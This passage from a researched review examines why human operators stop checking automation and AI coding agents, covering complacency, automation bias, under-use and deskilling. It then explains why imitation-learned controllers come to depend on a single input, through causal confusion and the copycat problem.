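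Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote each function, and the participant could inspect it, test it, change it or question the agent before handing it in. Two tasks had correct code, two had a defect that made automatic checks fail, and two had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. Participants were told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

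One silent defect was in a function that totaled a customer's bill. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39 percent. They were rarely in doubt about the others. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each participant had got:

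| Furthest point the participant reached | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but with no particular risk in mind | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures involved someone who didn't bother to check. More than half involved people who did extra checking that could not have exposed the problem. They reran an example that already worked, or asked the agent to review its own code. Like a second display on the tank's float gauge, these checks added no independent evidence.

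Successful participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for the others. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, while intermediate programmers fixed 39 percent and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Seeing the automatic checks fail may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as only suggestive.

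The study has no group that wrote the code by hand. Programmers make this sort of mistake too, and some participants might have forgotten the refunds if they had written the code themselves. The 39 percent therefore measures how well people catch an agent's mistakes, but a manager can't use it to judge whether a supervised agent's code contains more defects than code the same person writes alone.

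### An experiment that found almost no effect

Four years before the 33 percent result, two FAA researchers looked for complacency and largely failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours and spot pairs at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs but missed two, one in the first half hour and one near the end. The researchers predicted that the students with the aid would miss more of these pairs and take longer to find them, especially late in the session.

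The aid missed two conflicts, and each group had 20 students who could detect them. Students with the aid made 35 of 40 possible detections, and students without it made 36. Everyone detected the early conflict, and all nine failures to detect a conflict came in the last half hour.

The aid did slow students down at first. Those who had it took an average of 28 seconds to find the early conflict, compared with 14 seconds for those without it. By the end, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students slowed down over two hours of searching. A 14-second delay in finding an aircraft conflict matters, and late detection counts as complacency under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition. But the researchers expected dependence on the aid to grow over time, and the gap shrank instead.

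Two features of the study help reconcile this result with the later work. The students had only the radar screen to watch, and Parasuraman and colleagues also found no complacency when people had only gauges to monitor. The students also had a reason to keep scanning the altitude readings, because three Xs occasionally replaced an aircraft's altitude and the aid gave no help with these. Both groups found the Xs equally fast, and anyone looking for them was already looking where two matching altitudes would appear.

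The study was also small. Each group had 20 people, and 15 caught the late conflict with the aid, compared with 16 without it. A true difference of 25 percentage points would not be surprising given those numbers. The study is good evidence that an aid does not always make people stop looking, but it offers only weak support for this aid having no effect on detection.

### Ignoring good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and fail to use automation that would help them. In computer experiments by the psychologist Victor Riley, students could let an automatic system do part of their work, which was deciding whether a character was a letter or a number. Gawron (2019) reports in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organization MITRE, that only 35 percent used it under normal conditions and 50 percent under a heavy workload. Some of this reluctance was sensible, because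 the system was right 90 percent of the time in one condition but only half the time in another. However, the students did not use the system less after it failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) measured under-use more exactly. In this study, 127 people judged whether a signal was present, with and without a diagnostic aid. Task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between participants. The researchers compared each person's accuracy with that of an ideal decision-maker who gives the aid's advice and their own evidence the weight each deserves. Participants always fell short of that ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had most to gain from the aid.

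A simplified example shows how this adds errors. Suppose a person working alone is right in 70 percent of cases and the aid in 90 percent. If the person overrides the aid with their own judgment in a random quarter of cases, they are right 85 percent of the time. They make 50 percent more errors than if they had always followed the aid, even though they may feel that they are keeping a healthy distance from the machine.

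Physicians may have done something similar in an earlier trial of language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases either with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. The median score was 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review that discusses the trial. Physicians who had the model therefore achieved little of the possible improvement. Under-use is one explanation, but physicians who were new to such models may also have asked their questions badly and received worse answers.

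These findings are consistent with the evidence of over-reliance, since the same habit can produce both. If an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person follows it 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, that person rejects 18 correct recommendations and accepts 8 of the 10 wrong ones. A researcher who examines only the aid's errors will find that the person trusts it far too much, while one who scores all 100 cases may well find that the person would do better by trusting it more. The person can't tell the two kinds of case apart, so changing their general level of trust would reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

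### From the laboratory to the control room

These rates can't be transferred directly to a refinery or a cockpit, most obviously because automation there fails much less often. The better routine in the 1993 experiment failed 12 times an hour, whereas Indonesian investigators estimated that an angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX failed about once in a million hours. A participant could see more failures in one session than a pilot would see from that sensor in a career. People who have never seen a system fail have less reason to expect it, so real operators may well miss more failures than people in the laboratory do.

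The artificial setting could also have raised or lowered the rates. One of the programmers supervising the coding agent began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after learning between rounds that he or she had failed a task. Such suspicion makes people check more than they would at work. Another participant considered the tasks unimportant and said more serious work would have deserved more checking. In a real control room, mistakes have consequences, and colleagues or other alarms may catch what one person overlooks.

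Experience did not reliably prevent misses. Many participants were students, and experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study and the programmers. But every airline pilot who saw the false fire message acted on it, and the most discriminating readers did worse with the mammography software. The miss rate can depend more on which failures are tested than on who is tested. In the coding study, participants fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in the billing task and 8 percent in a task about scheduling conflicts, so a different selection of tasks would have produced a very different overall figure from the same 36 people.

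The comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the percentages. If people catch 97 percent of events without an aid and 59 percent of the same events with one, having the aid caused the difference, even if neither rate would be the same in an airliner. Designers should not assume that an operator's past detection rate will hold for a more reliable system.

Suppose an old alarm misses one fault in 10, and the operator catches 82 percent of those it misses. A new alarm misses only one in 1,000, but the operator now checks less and catches 33 percent of those. Out of 10,000 faults, 180 used to get past both, and now about seven do. The plant is much safer even though the operator is less watchful. But an engineer who assumed the operator would still catch 82 percent would have predicted that about two would get through.

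## Why do people stop checking?

People stop checking mainly because other work takes their attention and because their earlier checks hardly ever found anything wrong. Experiments support the first reason well. The second can be a sensible reason to check less, so it is hard to say when an operator who seldom checks is at fault. Researchers have also proposed trust, mental effort, shared responsibility and the prominence of automated messages as causes, but the evidence for each is weaker. Operators who rarely do a job themselves may also lose the skill they need to judge whether a machine is doing it properly.

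### Attention moves to the manual tasks

In the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants who neglected the manual steering saw a marker drift off target. If they neglected the gauges, usually nothing happened, because the automated routine corrected most malfunctions. According to the attention account, people therefore shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones and catch fewer of the automation's failures. This would explain why participants who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly all the failures.

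Metzger and Parasuraman tested this idea by tracking the eye movements of the air traffic controllers in their free-flight study. Controllers who missed the conflict that the aid failed to announce had looked at the radar display less often than when they worked without the aid. The comparison rests on one conflict and a small group of controllers, but the study measured where they looked instead of inferring it from the miss.

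However, a person can look straight at a gauge without taking in the reading. Duley and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, laid the automated gauges over the manual steering task, so that anyone steering was also looking at the gauges. Participants still missed failures. An eye tracker can therefore show that an operator never looked at a gauge, but it can't show whether an operator who did look noticed the reading.

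Participants in the 1993 experiment did much better when the routine's reliability varied, and competition for attention doesn't explain that difference. They must have learned something from the routine's behavior about how much attention they could spare. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, therefore combines attention with characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation.

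*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The network reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the influence of task complexity and the effect of occasionally handing control back to the operator. Because the network can't be smug or lazy, ordinary learning may be enough to produce the pattern. But experimenters already knew about these effects, and reproducing them is an easier test than predicting new ones.

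### Trust and effort

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Research shows that trust affects how much people rely on each other, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that it might also affect how much they rely on automation. If so, an operator who trusts a gauge would see less reason to check it.

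The 1993 results fit poorly with a simple version of this explanation. A routine that catches 14 of 16 malfunctions deserves more trust than one that catches 9, yet participants missed about the same share of failures with either, as long as its reliability stayed constant. Perhaps people trust whatever is predictable, but researchers would then have to measure trust separately from checking, because otherwise saying that participants trusted the routine only restates that they didn't check it.

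Mental effort is also a plausible cause, since careful checking is tiring and most checks find nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on the theory that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically and reserve slow, deliberate reasoning for harder ones. When an AI agent keeps asking for permission, approval becomes routine, and the user may stop paying close attention to the requests. Switching to deliberate reasoning mid-task is hard, so a dangerous request may get the same quick approval as the rest.

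In experiments with heavy workloads, it is hard to tell whether people were unable to check or preferred not to. The study of programmers supervising a coding agent is more informative. Most of the programmers who left a defect in place had done more than the required checks, which suggests that reluctance to check explained little in that study.

### Shared responsibility and prominent messages

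People may also check less because they regard the automation as a colleague who shares the job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups. Suppose one careful inspector catches 90 percent of faults. Two inspectors who work independently and just as carefully would together catch 99 percent. If each is less careful because of the other and catches only 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent, which is less than one careful inspector catches alone.

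In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person would reduce errors. Two-person simulator crews missed events that the automated aid didn't announce, and followed its wrong advice, about as often as people working alone. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this result, but so could a shared habit of looking at the aid first. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a second operator will catch what the first one misses, but only weak evidence about what either of them felt responsible for.

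Automated messages are also hard to ignore. A checklist that names an engine to shut down gives one clear instruction, while crews have to read and compare the instruments. That may be why three times as many crews shut down the less damaged engine with the electronic checklist as with the paper one. But the electronic checklist also seemed more authoritative because it sensed the state of the aircraft, and the experiment can't separate authority from prominence. People can also miss a warning that isn't prominent enough, such as the small letters on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver. Fairly strong evidence shows that display design affects what people use, but it doesn't show how much of automation bias comes from prominence alone.

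### Confidence in cues that repeat one another

An operator who looks for a second opinion may still choose one that adds little. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants predicted students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They felt more confident when the two tests were highly correlated, although uncorrelated tests allowed more accurate predictions. Agreement between two scores looks like confirmation, even when the tests measure nearly the same thing.

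Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues (2024), in *Normative or Confirmative*, describe this earlier finding and test whether people prefer such repetition when they have to pay for it. They measure the quality of a source by d′, the gap between its average reading when a problem is present and when it is absent, in standard deviations. Two independent sources can together reach at most

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

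A source with a d′ of 1.5 and an unbiased threshold is right 77 percent of the time. Two independent sources of that quality have a combined d′ of about 2.1 and are right about 86 percent of the time. Agreement between two copies of the same source may be reassuring, but accuracy stays at 77 percent.

In the experiment, participants played physicians who decided from a single number whether a patient needed treatment. They could pay a small fee for a decision aid's yes-or-no advice on the next 40 patients. The aid was right 68, 77 or 84 percent of the time, depending on the group. It based its advice on a reading that ranged from independent of the participant's number to identical to it.

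The 456 people in the final analysis mostly recognized the value of independent information. The more the aid's reading overlapped with their own, the less often they bought it. Buyers of the two better aids also trusted the independent versions most. The weakest aid was the only one trusted most when fully redundant, with an average of 3.9 out of 10 compared with 3.5 for the independent version. The 1973 result therefore doesn't mean people always prefer repetition.

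Unlike most operators, these participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* copied GPS coordinates onto a chart for more than a day without such feedback. The experiment also illustrates why overlapping sources are hazardous. When the readings were highly correlated, the aid tended to be wrong about the same patients whose own number was misleading, so its mistakes were harder to detect.

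### When is a check worth making?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures alone don't prove complacency. An operator can't watch several instruments all the time, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. To judge an operator, one has to know how often an ideal observer would check each instrument, given how quickly it changes and how serious a miss would be. An operator who checks less often than that is complacent, while one who checks more often is too skeptical and takes time from other tasks.

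They also object that calling behavior complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design. The aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance reproduces their objection in its article *Complacency*.

A simple calculation shows how rare checking can be rational. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 cycles, a missed failure costs 5,000 minutes of lost work, and a check catches 90 percent of failures. The average saving from checking one cycle is

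1/1,000 × 0.9 × 5,000 minutes = 4.5 minutes.

A check that takes one minute and saves 4.5 minutes on average is worth making. If the manufacturer improves the machine so that it fails ten times less often, the same check saves only 0.45 minutes on average and is no longer worth the time. The break-even point is one failure in 4,500 cycles. An operator who stops checking once the machine fails less often than that has made a sensible decision, although a failure will still happen eventually and an investigator will find that nobody checked.

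The calculation assumes that the operator knows the failure rate. If the machine fails at random once in 1,000 cycles on average, about 37 percent of operators will see no failure in their first 1,000 cycles. If they have no other way to know the risk, some of them will conclude that the machine is safer than it is. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) argues more generally that too little care before a disaster often results from rational calculation.

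*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the ideal-observer standard to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. This is compatible with the calculation above, where a one-minute check is worthwhile at both one failure in 100 cycles and one in 1,000.

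When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than those with other kinds of automation. The researchers concluded that complacency was not a good explanation for this, because the participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The participants may instead have needed time to learn how to divide their attention.

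Skipping a check may be rational for the operator but bad for everyone else. Suppose the machine again fails once in 1,000 cycles, but the operator bears only a tenth of the loss and customers bear the rest. A check still saves 4.5 minutes in total, but it saves the operator only 0.45 minutes and takes a full minute of the operator's time. An operator who considers only their own time will skip it.

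A reliable colleague can have the same effect. If someone else catches 90 percent of the failures, only one in 10,000 cycles has a failure left to find, and a second check is again worth 0.45 minutes. Skipping the second check for this reason is a rational form of diffusion of responsibility, but it goes wrong when each person assumes the other is checking.

Maćkowiak, of the European Central Bank, helped to develop an economic model of rare events in which people can process only a limited amount of information, so they plan for some situations and neglect others. They are least prepared for improbable situations in which the best action is unrelated to what they normally do. An operator who spends a shift watching a display and must suddenly take manual control is in much the same position. The model also identifies conditions under which society would gain if people thought harder about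 rare events than is in their own interest.

### Is complacency only a label?

A group of safety researchers doubts that "complacency" explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers treat as a scientific one. They make three charges:

1. The term replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into parts that someone can measure.
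2. No observation could prove it wrong.
3. People apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

The second charge, circularity, is easiest to see in an accident investigation. Investigators may say that an operator missed an alarm because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the alarm. The psychologist John Flach had warned in 1995 about the same circularity in explanations based on "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next.

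Alberdi (2009) lists automation bias, complacency and over-reliance among the overlapping terms for trusting a computer too much. Investigators also use the term "complacency" where there is no automation to monitor. In a review of accidents and near misses among British railway track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, applied in 75 percent of cases.

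One of the near misses happened near Doncaster in May 2015, when a team walked back to a work site along a line with trains running. They had walked the other way earlier without stopping the trains, and nothing had happened. All of them agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor, but the earlier walk explains much better why they took the risk, and it gives a manager something specific to change.

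In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rejected the criticism from Dekker and Hollnagel. They were also answering Dekker and Woods, who had argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002) that researchers should stop refining lists of which tasks suit people and which suit machines, and ask how to make the two work together. They cited many experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Researchers can measure each of these through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish it from how well the person performs, so claims about them can be shown to be false.

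The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because complacency, the critics' main example, is not one of those three concepts. Evidence that trust can be measured doesn't show that complacency is a good explanation for an accident.

The critics are right about many accident reports, where the missed signal is the only evidence of complacency. But their claim that no observation could count against complacency is too strong. If complacency means looking less often than an ideal observer would, an experimenter can compare how often people look with that ideal. Researchers made this comparison using the sampling model, and the result went against complacency. Looking rates are a feature of performance, which Dekker and Hollnagel themselves recommend studying instead of uncertain states of mind. A definition based on these rates answers much of their objection, but it doesn't explain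 why an operator looks too rarely, which could be due to attention, payoffs or something else.

The argument continues. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) says the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the attack on situation awareness. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) maintain in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the field still treats people as unreliable machine parts, even though systems often work only because people adapt when the design falls short.

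### Losing the skill to supervise

An operator may have the time and incentive to check but not know what to look for. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also notice when the automation fails and take over. Both duties require detailed knowledge of the process and practice in controlling it. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, so their skill declines, and the failures that remain are often the difficult ones.

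Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. She also found it ironic that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the work better than a person, then asks a person to judge whether it is doing the work properly. Hollnagel and Dekker add that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

Skill also affects whether a check is worth making. In the earlier calculation, a check that catches 90 percent of failures saves 4.5 minutes. If the operator's skill declines until the check catches only 30 percent, it saves 1.5 minutes. A two-minute check, which was worthwhile before the decline, now takes longer than the time it saves. An operator who stops checking gets even less practice at recognizing failures.

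Some of the best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

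The drop of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and these were experienced doctors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger. Because the study compared two periods, a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is only part of supervising it. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths will probably also be worse at spotting the ones the AI misses, but the study didn't test that.

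The evidence for AI agents is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to them in a position paper, which reviews other research but includes no new experiment. In one study they discuss, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither result establishes a lasting loss of skill. Developers may take shortcuts to save time and still be able to find the fault, and brain activity during one task doesn't show how well someone would do the next one alone.

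Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who start a job with an agent already doing most of it may never learn enough to catch the agent's mistakes. A before-and-after study like the one in Poland couldn't detect this, because it needs people who could once do the work unaided.

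## Why do learned controllers come to depend on one input?

Learned controllers come to depend on one input because training adjusts them only to match recorded examples or earn reward, and one input is often enough for that. This can happen in two ways. In *causal confusion*, a controller acts on something that accompanies the right action instead of on the reason for it. In competition between inputs, two signals are both useful, but one reduces the training error so quickly that the controller hardly learns to use the other. A human operator who stops checking other signals usually once knew how to check them, whereas a learned controller may never have learned.

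### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, introduce causal confusion with a hypothetical car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A developer uses behavioral cloning to train a controller on video of an expert's driving that shows both the road and the dashboard, and the controller learns to brake only when the light is on. That rule is almost always right in the recordings, but it is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the controller itself brakes. A second controller, with the same design but with the dashboard masked out of its video, has to respond to a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

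The rule fails because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a controller trains on and those it meets in use. While the expert drives, the expert decides when to brake, so the light is a good guide to what the expert is doing. Once the controller takes over, the light only shows whether the controller has just braked.

An experiment could show whether the expert brakes for the light or the pedestrian. If someone switched the light on and off by hand while the expert drove, the expert's braking would not change. Ordinary recordings contain no such experiment. Developers usually test a cloned controller on recordings they kept out of training, but the same expert made those too, so a controller that relies on the brake light also passes.

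### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple simulated control tasks and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two controllers of the same design on the same demonstrations, but gave one the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, that action appeared as a small symbol on the screen.

Both controllers predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings outside their training data. When their own actions were carried out, the one with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the other's performance or never matched it. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

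Because the researchers planted the misleading input, these tests show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019) between controllers that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's recent path as an input.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
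|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts alone would be weak evidence because they varied so much, by 5.7 either way with history and 2.6 without. The version without history did better on all three driving measures, though, and worse on the prediction measure. The comparison can't show which part of the history caused the trouble. Causal confusion is de Haan and colleagues' interpretation of someone else's results. The original paper reports only that trajectory history hurt behavioral cloning, and it predicts that the same information would help controllers that plan or learn by reinforcement.

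### Copying the last action

A car's recent path reveals what the driver was just doing, so a controller that receives this path as input can learn to repeat the previous action instead of responding to what is in front of it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and argue that it accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion.

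One example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording of an expert driver lasts 60 seconds, the expert makes ten decisions a second, and the light turns green once. A controller that always repeats the expert's last action makes one mistake in 600 decisions. When it drives the car itself, it repeats its own last action, so it never leaves the light.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the previous action is easy to recover from the inputs. Camera images can reveal the previous action even without any record of past actions, because two successive frames show whether the car was moving.

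To test this, they cloned experts on six simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, and gave each controller the current and previous observations. They then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned controller was more predictable than its expert in all six tasks, with a prediction error about 3 times lower for a running "half-cheetah" and nearly 40 times lower for a humanoid. This doesn't prove copying, because smooth movement also makes actions predictable. But the more predictable controllers also tended to earn less reward, and some failures were easy to recognize. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some half-cheetahs never started to move.

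*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) reports a case in a simulated drone that flies through forests. Its inputs include a camera image with depth, the position of its goal and its own last command. After training on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight, it matched the expert's velocity on new frames with a median error of 0.02 meters a second, but then failed all 60 of its missions.

Lee traced the failure by replacing one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Changing the last command shifted the drone's output by a median of 0.85 meters a second, compared with 0.01 for changing the image or goal. When Lee trained a new controller without the last command, it copied the drone's measured velocity instead and also failed every mission. A later version without either input did respond to the image and the goal, but it matched the expert much less closely. Lee trained each version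 only once, so another training run might give somewhat different figures, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the original controller relied on the last command.

Inputs other than past actions can also mislead a controller. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a two-armed robot that learned to pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Its performance dropped sharply after a mild change to the scene, because it had learned to base its actions on the surroundings as well as on the cube.

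### Would more recordings help?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the emphasis on causes and attributes the problem to feedback. A controller's actions change its later inputs, and some inputs that predict the expert's actions well also create strong feedback loops. On this view, developers should measure the resulting distribution shift and correct for it directly.

The disagreement bears on whether more data could solve the problem. Every stop in the brake-light recordings includes a moment when the pedestrian is already in the road and the light is still off. To fit those moments, a controller would have to respond to the pedestrian, so training a flexible enough network on enough recordings should eliminate the brake-light rule. De Haan and colleagues' results partly support this, since some of the controllers that had learned the wrong cue caught up with the others when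 given extra demonstrations.

More recordings can't help if they leave out something that affected both the situation and the expert's action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* acknowledges this exception, and Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, build a general theory around it. They separate hidden influences that the expert knew about from those the expert didn't. In their example, a program learns to price airline tickets from past fares. The experts knew about seasonal demand, which the records omit, but not about changes in operating costs, which also affected the fares.

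A cloned program that can see past fares then learns

predicted fare = what the experts would have intended + the cost effect that past fares reveal.

The second term doesn't shrink with more data; the program just reproduces it more precisely. Shao and colleagues can remove the term if cost changes far enough apart in time are independent, because older fares then carry no information about the current disturbance.

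Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that robots that need a memory come to depend on one input because the recordings they learn from cover a limited range of histories. If each step can go in two ways, there are about 1,000 possible histories after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. Skilled demonstrators produce only a few of them, and hardly any that contain mistakes.

One of their simulated robots had to enter a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed each time, so it had to remember how many it had pressed. The researchers also trained the controller to report this count. It reported the count more accurately on new expert recordings, but on its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent and its success rate from 56 to 19 percent. Even when training includes the right information, a controller can learn to infer it from clues that disappear once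 it makes a mistake.

A longer history doesn't always hurt performance this much. Mark and colleagues found that their controllers relied less on misleading clues when each prediction covered the next 50 actions instead of the next 10. A controller that only repeats the last action will usually be wrong somewhere in those 50. On some tasks in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), which draws on nearly 200 trained controllers, simple design changes kept performance steady or improved it as the history grew longer.

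Some newer controllers show the opposite tendency. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared older controllers, which output a single best guess, with diffusion controllers, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions. On three simulated tasks, the older controllers' actions were easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's were, as the copycat problem would suggest. The diffusion controllers' actions were much harder to predict than the expert's, and Torne and colleagues conclude that these controllers make too little use of the past. Newer designs can still copy, however, as Lee's drone did. It generates its actions by a method closely related to diffusion, though it received its last command directly, which made copying especially easy.

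### Two sensors that always agree

A controller can neglect a good input even when none of its inputs is misleading. Suppose two perfect sensors measure how far the water in a tank is above its target level. One reports in feet and the other in yards, so the first number is always three times the second. A controller has to open a drain valve in proportion to the excess. If q is the excess in yards and the correct valve setting is also q, the controller computes

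setting = w₁ × 3q + w₂ × q,

where training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. Any pair with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives the right setting every time. The controller could use the feet sensor alone (w₁ = ⅓, w₂ = 0), the yards sensor alone (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) or any mixture. Because the sensors never disagree in the recordings, the data can't favor one choice over another, and the outcome depends on how training searches.

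The usual method is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much that change would reduce the error. Let e be the setting minus q, and let training minimize ½e². The slopes are

slope for w₁ = e × 3q

slope for w₂ = e × q.

The slope for w₁ is always three times as steep as the slope for w₂. If both weights start at zero, w₁ therefore stays three times as large as w₂ throughout training. Putting w₁ = 3w₂ into 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives 10w₂ = 1, so w₂ = 0.1 and w₁ = 0.3. The feet sensor supplies 0.3 × 3q = 0.9q, or 90 percent of the output, and the yards sensor the other 10 percent. The ratio is nine to one because the larger input's weight grows three times as fast and each unit of that weight has three times the effect.

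With q = 1 and a step size of 0.05, training goes like this:

| Step | Output from the feet sensor | Output from the yards sensor | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| Eventually | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The yards sensor could have controlled the valve alone. If it were the only input, its weight would rise to 1, although the error would shrink by only 5 percent a step instead of by half. In joint training, the feet sensor removes most of the error first. Both slopes contain the error, e, as a factor, so the yards sensor's weight stops growing as the error disappears.

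Suppose the feet sensor sticks at zero. The inputs are then 0 and q, so the valve opens to 0.1q, a tenth of what the tank needs, even though the yards sensor is still correct. If the yards sensor had stuck at zero instead, the valve would have opened to 0.9q, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

Converting both readings to yards before training would make each sensor contribute half the output, so either sensor sticking at zero would halve the response. That is better than losing nine tenths, but the setting is still wrong because the controller adds the readings without comparing them. Without conversion, a larger difference in scale increases the dependence. An input k times as large as the other contributes k² ÷ (k² + 1) of the output, which is 99 percent when k is 10.

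### Robots that rely on their joints

Researchers call each kind of input to a robot, such as camera images or force readings, a *modality*. One modality is *proprioception*, the robot's measurements of its own state, such as its joint angles or how far its gripper is open. Proprioception should help a robot move precisely, but results are mixed. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) note that one earlier project found clear improvements from adding it to vision, while another found that it generally made controllers worse.

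In their own tests, adding proprioception in the usual way lowered success rates. Across eight simulated tasks, controllers that used only cameras succeeded 73 percent of the time on average, and those that also received proprioception succeeded 63 percent of the time. On six tasks with real robots, the camera-only controllers succeeded in 76 of 120 attempts and the others in 52.

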